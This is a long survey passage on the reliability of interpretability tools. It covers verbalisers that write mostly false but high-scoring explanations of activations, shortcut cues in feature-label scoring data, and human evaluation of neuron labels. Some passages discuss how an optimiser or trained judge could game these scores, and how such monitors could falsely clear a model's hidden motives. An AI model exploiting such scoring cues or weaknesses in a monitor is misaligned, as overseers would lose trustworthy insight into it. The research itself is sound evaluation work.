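In the main experiment, Claude had to work out the most important features of each snippet and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it nearly always quoted the snippet's last words correctly.

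The false guesses were harder to learn from at first. After the warm start, the reconstructor's FVE was 0.33 with Claude's false guesses and 0.61 with the ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning then closed almost all of the gap.

The researchers ran both systems on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each text into claims and grade them. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, so the claim that a passage is about dogs is plausible if the passage is about greyhounds. They avoid the word "true" because nobody knows exactly what Qwen was computing.

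| Claude's guesses | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The ordinary system made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the false-start system, but its FVE was only 0.02 higher, a gap that might be no larger than the difference between two runs of the same system. Training made the false-start system's claims plausible slightly more often, but 99.3% were still implausible at the end. Training also made the ordinary system's claims plausible much less often than they had been after it learned from the guesses.

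The two systems' texts can look alike. One test passage from a fitness blog recommends following a set on a squat machine with resistance exercises done by hand, and breaks off at "a manual exer".

| Part of the text | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of document | Marketing for resistance equipment, for elderly and disabled people exercising at home | A book on designing exercise programmes for rehabilitation |
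| Supposed quotation | "requiring a lengthy exer" | "include a general exer" |
| Last token | "exer", probably the start of "exercise routine" | "exer", part of a cut-off word, perhaps leading to "routine involving balance drills" |

Neither quotation is in the passage. A reader of either text would learn that the passage is about exercise and stops in the middle of a word, but would be misled about most of the rest. The example also suggests that the grades are somewhat harsh. The false-start text describes the subject and the cut-off word correctly, but in sentences that also contain errors, and a grader that scores whole claims may give little credit for the correct parts.

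### Why false text can score well

The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true details, above all the last token, carry most of the score.

Evidence for this comes from *some observations about nla explanations*, a post about the verbaliser that Anthropic released for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all the explanations it examines have three parts, covering the kind of document, a quoted phrase and the last token. Deleting the last part harmed the reconstruction much more than deleting the first two, which made it only slightly worse. Activations were also easier to reconstruct when the last token was a whole word than when it was a space or punctuation mark. A word like "rhythmic" gives a good idea of what the model is processing, whereas a space could appear almost anywhere.

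On Qwen, the researchers trained another system from only the last paragraph of each of Claude's ordinary guesses. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps. The last token may not account for all of that score, because the verbaliser could learn to put other information into that paragraph. A simple way to measure the token's share would be to score a baseline that always guesses the average activation for the given token.

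If this explanation is right, a reader gains little from the reliable part of the text, because anyone using the verbaliser normally has the passage and can see its last token. A reader could learn something new from the other claims, but the score is hardly any evidence that they are true.

The activation may not contain the details that the verbaliser describes. Dingeto fitted simple decoders to Qwen's activations at individual tokens. After correcting for chance, their accuracy was roughly 18% for the general subject and 6% for specific facts. If the activation lacks those facts, a verbaliser that writes in a detailed style has to invent them.

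The other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, as it could learn to read "rabbit" as tax. Writing $z$ for the true text and $g$ for a rule that gives each true text its own false replacement,

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid g(z)] = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

Every claim could then be wrong without lowering the FVE at all.

The researchers compare a real pattern, if it exists, to subliminal learning, in which a model told to prefer a certain animal generates numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal. Claude's false statements could similarly reflect the passages it had read, even when no person could see how.

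*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a partly visible pattern. The source gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the verbaliser's text mentions a "Scott Gellell" and a "Tracy Ellzell". Both names are wrong, but a reconstructor could use the resemblance between their endings and that of the real name. In the Gemma post, replacing paragraphs with ones from another text was also consistently worse than deleting them, so the content of the less important paragraphs has some effect on the reconstructor.

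Under this explanation, the text contains a lot of information, but in a code. A person who took the words literally would be wrong about nearly everything, even though the text scored very well.

The two explanations could both be partly true. One way to tell them apart would be to swap reconstructors, as Dingeto did, and give the false-start texts to the ordinary system's reconstructor. The reconstruction should stay about as good if the score comes from the last token, and become much worse if it depends on a pattern that the false-start pair learned together. The direct evidence so far favours the last-token explanation, at least for the ordinary systems.

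A quick follow-up run fits either explanation. Its warm start taught the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. A reconstructor given the real 64 tokens had an FVE of 0.81, but the verbaliser reproduced them very badly, and the pair together reached only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, and by then the verbaliser was writing new passages in the style of the original. For a speech by Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote a solemn passage about friendship that ended with the right phrase. Chalnev had described similar behaviour in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, where the texts were usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation.

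Readers can't rely on the reconstruction score to pick out the false claims, either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test of whether the true account of an activation gives a better reconstruction than other texts. It did in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. But when the other text was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have heard that these texts reveal a model's thoughts will treat them as testimony, and treat the absence of a suspicious thought as clearing the model.

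### Accuracy in larger systems

The experiments used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual documents. The shortage of documents probably isn't the main problem. Lek and colleagues checked the version that Anthropic released for the same model and found that the passage contradicted or did not support 92.6% of its claims.

| System | FVE | Claims judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
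| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Anthropic's release | 0.75 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rerun by Lek and colleagues | about 0.75 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | 0.61 | 64% of themes, 28% of named entities, 24% of details |

Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 has the lowest FVE in the table and by far the most accurate claims. This comparison is loose, because FVE depends on how a model's activations vary, and one model's activations may be easier to rebuild than another's. The graders also differed, with Opus 4.8 grading the first two rows, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the next two and Claude Haiku 4.5 the last. Comparing the two starts on Qwen gives much better evidence, because the model, method and grader were the same.

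Larger verbalisers seem to be more accurate. In Anthropic's releases for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, about 24% of claims were supported, roughly three times the share for Qwen. The researchers tried the false start only on Qwen2.5-7B, so a larger verbaliser might recover more of the truth after the same start.

All these figures come from models, not people. The two ordinary Qwen systems got similar results from different graders, which is mildly reassuring. A harder problem is that a claim can be false about the passage but still be right about what the model represents. A model reading about Korean royal records may well represent a famous chronicle that the passage never names. This could justify some of the invented names, but it is hard to see how it could justify calling a blog post a book.

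Studies disagree on whether training makes the texts less accurate. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it less likely that reinforcement learning directly rewards such claims. On Qwen, the share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds. Lek and colleagues retrained the system on Qwen, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences both increased as FVE rose. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96.

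The difference may come from the size of the models or from the length of the texts, since Anthropic's limit for the Claude models was close to 500 tokens. A change in the mix of claims could also lower the average. At the rates for Opus 4.6, a text with equal numbers of claims about themes and details would be 44% accurate, while one with four details for every theme would be 32% accurate, though neither kind of claim would be less reliable.

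Lek and colleagues also found that the texts became more useful while becoming less accurate. They gave a judge model a text without its passage and asked questions about the passage. As a control, they gave it the text for a closely related passage with a different answer. The right text made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the control text did before reinforcement learning, and about three to eleven times as probable within a few hundred steps. With Anthropic's released texts, the judge could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, though knowing the last token must make that much easier.

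False claims may result partly from the particular reward used. Squared error rewards a text only for improving the reconstructor's single best guess. If an activation could point up, down, left or right, a text that ruled out up and down would earn nothing, because the average of left and right is still zero. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 72% on Qwen and 61% on Gemma, compared with 84% and 78% in their ordinary rerun. The judge's answers were about as accurate as before. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward doesn't check them against the passage either.

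### A later test by some of the method's authors

Three of the method's authors helped test it on another question in August 2026. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) measured whether interpretability tools help an AI agent predict how editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30.

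The agent read the original conversation, and in some runs it could also request the verbaliser's texts for up to 32 tokens at a time. The texts didn't improve its predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Labelled SAE features didn't help either. The texts sometimes contained useful information, such as a memorised association, but at other times they misled the agent or left out what it needed. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

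This was a demanding test because the agent could already infer a good deal from the conversation. In the earlier audits, where the verbaliser had helped, researchers had deliberately trained the hidden motive into the model. Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether success on such models carries over to behaviour that nobody trained in deliberately.

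## Scores that can be earned without reading the label

A false-start verbaliser can score well with mostly false text, but its reconstructor still needs the text. Much of the public data for scoring feature labels is a weaker test, because a simple rule can score well on it with no label at all. Chen found this in October 2026 by examining the test items of four public scoring systems. Each item is a passage, often with some tokens marked, and the right answer depends on whether the feature is active there.

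### One item and a rule that ignores the label

The largest set came from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of many fuzzing runs alongside its labels. Chen took 500 random SAE features for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs. Each feature has 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. The judge was nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

Neuronpedia cuts the active passages to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is strongest. In 91.3% of these passages, the peak is on the centre token, the ninth.

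Suppose that a feature fires on "stop" after "can't", and count each word as one token. An active item might be "She said to the others that we can't stop now because the train is leaving in ten", with "stop" marked. An inactive item might be "The museum opens at nine and the last guided tour of the old harbour begins at four", with "opens", "last", "harbour" and "begins" marked. The judge is supposed to compare the marked words with the label, but it could instead follow a rule that checks only whether the ninth word is marked. It would then answer yes for the first item, because "stop" is marked, and no for the second, because "guided" is not. Both answers are correct, but the judge would give the same answers with any label.

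Over the stored runs, this rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the judges.

The number of marks also reveals the answer. In an active passage, every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak gets a mark, for an average of 1.9 marks. Every inactive passage for the same feature gets a fixed number of marks, based on how many tokens the feature fires on, however weakly, and this number averages 3.6. A rule that answers no whenever an item has exactly this number of marks scores 0.969. By Chen's count, inactive passages have nearly twice as many marks as active ones, although according to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, a page describing the score, both have the same proportion of highlighted tokens.

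The centre rule's exact score is uncertain because the stored runs don't record which tokens had marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's current code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would change only the positions of the marks in inactive passages. In the inferred version, the random number generator restarts from the same seed every time, so the marks are in the same places in every inactive passage and almost never in the centre. With properly random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880, still above the judges' average, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, so its score of 0.969 is the safer figure.

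### Other data with similar faults

Chen found comparable rules for two more systems and for newer runs on Neuronpedia.

| Items | Rule | Rule's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, fuzzing | Yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, fuzzing | No if the item has the inactive number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B, fuzzing | No if the item has the inactive number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
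| Delphi's default settings, fuzzing | No if one particular position has a mark | 0.978 | none stored |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | Active throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

Removing one cue often left another. In the Gemma runs, the peak can fall anywhere in a 127-token passage, which lowers the centre rule's score to 0.552, but the number of marks still reveals the answer. This result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. Delphi no longer centres its active passages by default, but it always marks inactive passages three quarters of the way through, where few active passages have a mark. The fourth system, SAEBench, centres its passages but shows them without marks, so none of these rules applies.

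The last row of the table uses a different kind of cue, the order of the passages. OpenAI's released data lists each neuron's five most active passages first, followed by the random ones. Predicting 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for all the others gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. The rule did better than GPT-4 on 287 of 400 neurons. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. The comparison shows how well a judge could score by knowing only which passages are active, without knowing which tokens in them matter.

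A simulation score can be split to measure this:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-b)(1-\hat b)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{b\,\hat b}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ measures how well the predictions follow the activations within passages, and $r_{\text{between}}$ measures how well the passages' average predictions match their average activations. The term $b$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat b$ is the same share for the predictions. If a predictor gives every token in a passage the same value, the first term disappears and the score can't exceed $\sqrt{b}$. On OpenAI's data this limit averages 0.288, so someone who knew only each passage's average activation could score well above GPT-4.

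Another fault in Delphi is that it uses the same random seed to choose passages for the explainer and for the test, so the explainer has already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature. Assuming that all 50 are active, a label that fitted only those ten would score (0.20 + 1.00)/2 = 0.60, a little above chance. The overlap probably has little effect on an ordinary label, but it favours labels that list details from the explainer's passages, such as the 89-word list that Parkhamchuk and Payne found among Delphi's labels.

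### What the marks can give away

Chen also gives a limit on how well any rule can do if it uses only the marks. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of mark patterns on active items and $P_-$ the distribution on inactive ones. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\big)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of patterns. Suppose the distributions differ only in how often the centre token has a mark, which is 95% of the time on active items and 20% on inactive ones. The distance is then 0.75, and no rule based on the marks can score above (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. The centre rule reaches this limit because it is right on 95% of active items and 80% of inactive ones.

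If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. This suggests a simple way to build fair items, which is to mark each inactive passage in the same positions as a randomly chosen active passage of the same feature and length. In the example above, the museum sentence would have a single mark on "guided". A judge would then have to look at the word and the label to know that the answer is no. Chen worked out this method but did not build or score any items with it.

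Matching the marks wouldn't make a fuzzing test completely fair. The bound doesn't cover rules that use the words of the passage, and a label as broad as "the word stop" could still score as well as before.

### A test on passages without the position cue

Chen first tried to remove the position cue by joining four stored passages together, but the peaks were then at the centres of the four pieces. A rule that picked those four positions had a simulation score of 0.496, slightly above the 0.476 of a judge with the real labels.

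Chen then cut new 64-token passages for 49 of the features from a large collection of web text. Each feature had about five passages in which it was active, with its peak at a random position, and five chosen at random. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

To check whether the judge was using the labels, Chen shuffled them, so that the judge got the same passages with a label written for a different feature. A judge that relied on the layout of the passages would score about as well with the wrong label as with the right one.

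| Predictor | Simulation score on the new passages |
|---|---|
| Jev, real label | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled label | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real label | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled label | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

Jev did better with the real label for 46 of the 49 features. The within-passage part of the score contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, so Jev was mostly picking out the right tokens and not just the right passages. Llama's result is less secure, because a rule that used the true activations to choose the best position for each feature did about as well.

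The shuffled-label control is easy to run because it needs no new passages or people. Paulo and colleagues had already included scores for random labels in their comparisons. But the control is a weak test of a label. Another feature's label is usually about something else, so even a vague or overly broad label will easily outscore it. A private code shared by the explainer and the judge would also outscore it, since shuffling would attach the code to the wrong feature. The control can show that a score depends on the label, but not that a person would understand the label as the judge does.

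### Inflated scores and wrong choices

The high scores of these rules don't show that the judges followed them. A judge that consistently followed the centre cue would have scored about 0.98, but the judges averaged 0.838. Chen also looked among the first 50 features for items that the centre rule gets wrong. There were 16 for each of three judges, who got 14, 14 and 15 right. This is some evidence that they weren't following the centre cue, though 16 items are too few to rule out occasional use.

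It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the rule based on the number of marks was too, with rank correlations of about 0.3. They may have picked up on the cue, or features that fire sharply on one clear token may be easier for both the judges and the rule. Scoring the same items with shuffled labels would test this more directly.

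Chen did not show that the cues put features in the wrong order, either. Jev's average simulation score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new ones. But the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, so features that scored well on one set mostly scored well on the other. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share that were inactive, so the position cue may not account for the whole drop. On artificial rankings, Chen's test for harmful reordering was positive only when the cue contributed at least about 60% of the ranking, so it would probably miss a milder effect.

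Choosing between labels for a single feature, as an optimiser does, is a separate matter. Chen scored 105 labels for the 49 features on both sets of passages. The same label came first on both sets for 36 features, and different labels came first for the other 13. But the best label differed between two random halves of the same set nearly as often as between halves of different sets. With about ten passages per feature, the scores were too noisy to tell whether the cue had changed any choices.

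In principle, a cue can raise every score without changing which label wins. Suppose a judge follows the centre cue on 80% of items and uses the label on the rest. If two labels would score 0.90 and 0.70 when the judge used them throughout, and the cue alone scores 0.979, their scores become

$$0.8 \times 0.979 + 0.2 \times 0.90 = 0.963, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.979 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.923$$

The better label still scores higher, but by 0.04 instead of 0.20. With only five inactive passages, one wrong answer on any of them changes the balanced accuracy by 0.10, so chance errors could easily reverse the order. Both scores would also look excellent to someone who didn't know about the cue.

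Inflated scores also make comparisons between projects unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text, passages, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE, on all four scoring methods they tried. In their rewording test, the consistency of fuzzing scores was only 0.24 and 0.27 on the two models, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation. Someone choosing labels by fuzzing score might therefore be choosing partly between equivalent wordings. The experiment didn't test for Chen's cues, so it doesn't show whether they contributed.

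### How an optimiser could learn a cue

Even if today's judges ignore these cues, a search over labels could find wording that makes a judge use them. For example, a judge that correctly applied the label "the word in the middle of the passage" to Neuronpedia's items would score close to the centre rule's 0.979 on almost any feature, well above the 0.838 that judges average with real labels. Yet the label describes only how Neuronpedia cut the passages. Language models are not very good at counting tokens, so this label might not work well, and Chen did not search for labels of this kind. But a thorough search would keep any wording that made the judge accept passages with a mark near the centre, even if nobody knew why it worked.

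An ordinary explainer is less likely to write such a label, because its task is to describe the text it is given. The risk grows when scores are used to train the explainer, which Paulo and colleagues suggest doing. If the items are faulty, phrases that suit the layout could earn higher rewards, and the explainer would then use them more often.

Training the judge creates a more direct risk, that it will learn to score well without using the label. Chen trained a small model, with 22.7 million parameters, to take a label and a passage and predict which tokens were active. The training data was Neuronpedia's stored passages for 360 features. On 100 other features, the model's predictions correlated at 0.526 with the real activations. The same kind of model trained with blank labels reached 0.438, or 83% of that.

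The position cue may not account for all of the 0.438, because the model also had the words of the passage and could have learned that features in general fire more often on some kinds of words than on others. But the cue was available to learn, since always predicting the centre token gives a correlation of 0.732 on the stored passages, higher than either version of the model achieved.

When Chen tested the first model on the new passages, its score fell 63% to 0.193, while Jev's fell 31%. On the stored passages, the first model kept 31% of its score with shuffled labels, and Jev kept 6%. However, with a blank label, the model trained on real labels kept only 12% of its score, below the 50% that Chen had set in advance as a sign of a shortcut. Chen notes that this model was never given a blank label in training, so the low score may only reflect the unfamiliar input.

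This matters for projects like Transluce's that select labels with a trained judge, although Chen did not examine Transluce's passages and they may not contain such a cue. Developers normally test a trained judge on new features, but this would not reveal the problem. The new features' passages have the same layout, so a judge that barely used the labels could still score well. Training a second judge without labels, as Chen did, is a simple way to measure how much of the score depends on them.

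### Accurate labels for a model that has learned nothing

If the items are fair and the judge uses the label as a person would, a high score means that the label describes when the feature fires. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) showed that a high score may still reveal little about what the model has learned.

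They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and, for comparison, on versions of the same models that had learned little or nothing. One version had its original weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights. A third kept the trained vectors for individual tokens, called embeddings, and had random weights everywhere else. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

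On the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but on the smallest models the random versions did worse. An earlier study of one-layer models also found a clear difference between the two.

In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the word "papers" had a different vector on every occurrence. Scores then fell almost to chance. By contrast, a network with random weights transforms the same word in a similar way each time, so an SAE can still find a feature for "papers" even though the network is untrained.

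Their examples from the largest model show what such features look like.

| Version of the model | Word on which the feature fired most | Substance of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, layer 4 | "papers" | The word "papers", often for written documents |
| Random except embeddings, layer 24 | "tasks" | Nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs |
| Random except embeddings, layer 12 | "small" | Adjectives of size, or things described by size |
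| Fully random, layer 20 | "Stark" | Nouns for people or entities with authority over something |

The last label is wrong, since the passages mention the town of Starkville and the film character Tony Stark. The label for "tasks" would let a person predict many of the activations. The passages for "papers" mention academic, vehicle and abrasive papers, so that feature seems to respond to the word regardless of its meaning. A reader who didn't know where these labels came from might well conclude that the model had a concept of documents or of work.

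To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. With $p_t$ for the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 if it fires on only one token. In the trained model, average entropy rose in later layers, while in the random versions it tended to stay low. The trained model also had some features with both high entropy and high scores, meaning they fired on many different words and still had accurate labels. Those features are the best candidates for something the model has learned, but an average score doesn't separate them from features that fire on a single word.

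Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, and they recommend routine comparisons with random models. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one family of models, and one model wrote and scored all the labels.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found much the same thing when they randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. They froze either the directions that features add to the rebuilt activations or the weights that determine when features fire at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from random starting values. These versions reached automatic label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that training found the right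 features. The labels could still be right, because the parts that could learn may have been enough to produce features with clear labels.

Scores based on what a feature does may better separate trained features from random ones. On Paulo and colleagues' causal score, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random one, especially when the changes to the features were large. Their test used a trained language model throughout, so it doesn't show how features from Heap and colleagues' random models would score.

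## What people say when they are asked

Heap and colleagues used one model to write and score labels, and nobody checked whether the labels helped people. As early as 2009, researchers compared automatic scores for topic models, an older way of summarising text, with people's answers, and the two did not always agree.

### A warning from topic models

A topic model takes a large collection of documents and produces topics, each a list of words with probabilities. A topic with "goal", "striker" and "league" near the top is easy to name. Researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood, the probability a model assigns to documents it hasn't seen.

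In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topic models with a better likelihood had topics that people could understand. They gave people the five most probable words of a topic, plus one word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and asked them to find the intruder. The intruder is easy to find in "goal, match, tax, striker, league, referee". People who see no connection between the topic's words have to guess, and will be right about one time in six.

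"Reading Tea Leaves" fitted three kinds of topic model (probabilistic latent semantic indexing, latent Dirichlet allocation and the correlated topic model) to articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. Models with higher likelihood often had topics that were harder for people to understand. The correlated topic model generally had the best likelihood, but people tended to do worse at finding the intruders (words that did not belong) in its topics.

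Researchers then turned to automatic coherence scores, which were meant to stand in for human judgement. A common one measures how often a topic's top words appear near each other in ordinary text. For two words, with $p$ for the share of short stretches of text that contain them, it is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(w_1, w_2)}{p(w_1)\,p(w_2)}}{-\log p(w_1, w_2)}$$

Coherence is 1 if a topic's words only ever appear together and 0 if they appear independently. It matched people's judgements fairly well on the older models, and researchers then used it to compare newer ones based on neural networks. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, had people rate topics and look for intruders for one classical model and two neural ones. Coherence scores showed one model to be clearly better in cases where the human results did not.

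The second case, coherence, is the closer parallel to feature labels. Coherence had passed a comparison with people's judgements, but on a different generation of models from the ones it later ranked. Likelihood was never meant to measure understanding, so its failure is not very surprising.

### Which measures notice a bad label

Human raters can also miss faults in a label if they see only the inputs that activate the neuron most. As the pet neuron example showed, they can then tell whether the label is too narrow but not whether it is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 measures for similar failures, using two checks on neurons whose correct label they knew or could closely approximate.

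Let $c_i$ be 1 if the label fits input $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, over $n$ inputs. The Missing Labels Test makes the label too narrow by turning each 1 into a 0 with probability one half. The Extra Labels Test makes it too broad by turning each 0 into a 1 with probability

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{n - \sum_i c_i}$$

which on average doubles the number of inputs that the label fits. A sound measure should give a lower score both times. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

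A measure can fail when a feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and the right label fits exactly those 100.

| Measure | Right label | Half the fits removed | Fits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of inputs a label covers adds 100 wrong ones, but these are only 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so balanced accuracy hardly changes. On real neurons, balanced accuracy detected the narrow label 98.7% of the time and the broad one 53.7%. Most published detection and fuzzing scores are accuracies of this kind. Correlation on top-and-random passages detected the broad label 60.3% of the time.

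Precision and the difference in average activation instead miss labels that are too narrow. Tests in which a model writes new inputs from the label miss them too, because those inputs can't show what else activates the feature. Plain accuracy and rank correlation fail both checks. F1, Pearson correlation on evenly drawn inputs, cosine similarity, the overlap measure IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve pass both.

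Passing these checks is a low bar, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. The checks also assume that someone has correctly decided which inputs each label fits. If a judge misread the label, the values of $c_i$ would be wrong, and no choice of formula could correct them.

### Paying people to look at images

Calculating the correlation requires an answer for every input, including the thousands that don't activate the neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found a way to estimate it from a small number of human answers. They described an enlarged study in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

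The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each task showed a label and 15 images, and the worker selected the images that fitted the label. An answer about one image cost 0.4 cents, so three answers for each of 50,000 images would cost $600 per label.

A small random sample would not do instead. If a label fits 50 of the 50,000 images, a sample of 180 will contain none of them 84% of the time. The researchers therefore drew images unevenly. Correlation is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$, where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ says whether the label fits, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The images that matter most are those for which this product is large. Nobody knows $\bar c_i$ before asking people, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with texts, supplied a rough estimate $\hat c_i$:

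$$q(x_i) = 0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\,p(x_i), \qquad q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\hat c_i|$$

Here $q$ is the chance of drawing an image and $p$ is its chance under even sampling. Weighting each answer by $p/q$ corrects for the uneven draw. Sampling this way reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

The workers also made many mistakes, giving the wrong answer about 23% of the time on images whose category was known. (The 2025 version, which tested five neurons instead of ten, had put this at 13%.) For a rare concept, an error rate like that produces far more false sightings than true ones. The researchers therefore turned the answers into a probability. If $a$ of $m$ workers say that the label fits, the error rate is $\eta$, and $\pi$ is the probability before anyone answers, then

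$$P(\text{fits}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^a\,\eta^{m-a} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^a\,(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

If two of three workers say yes, a majority vote would count the image as a fit. With $\pi = 0.05$, the formula gives a probability of only 0.15 that it fits, because it is more likely that both workers are mistaken than that the image contains a rare concept. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of studying 1,000 neuron-label pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160.

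The researchers could also take $\pi$ from SigLIP, which made the estimates more accurate in their tests. But the score then depends heavily on SigLIP, so it isn't an independent human check on that model. With the same two votes out of three, the score is 0.97 if SigLIP's $\pi$ is 0.9 and 0.03 if it is 0.01.

For its main result, the study compared five ways of labelling neurons in two image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT), with 100 neurons from each. SigLIP had already scored the same methods by simulation. The table gives average correlations for SigLIP alone, for people with a fixed $\pi$ of 0.05, and for people combined with SigLIP.

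| Labelling method | ResNet: SigLIP | ResNet: people | ResNet: both | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: people | ViT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.297 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
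| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.150 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The 2025 paper concluded that the methods kept a stable order between automatic and human scores. In the newer figures, the order is nearly the same when the two are combined: only CLIP-Dissect and INVERT swap, and only on the ResNet. With human scores alone, the top two methods are still the same on both networks, but MAIA drops from third place to last on the ViT. MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on a neuron, and Describe-and-Dissect both use a language model. Neither beat the simpler methods overall, which *Beyond Top Activations* attributes to their focus on the most activating images and to uneven quality.

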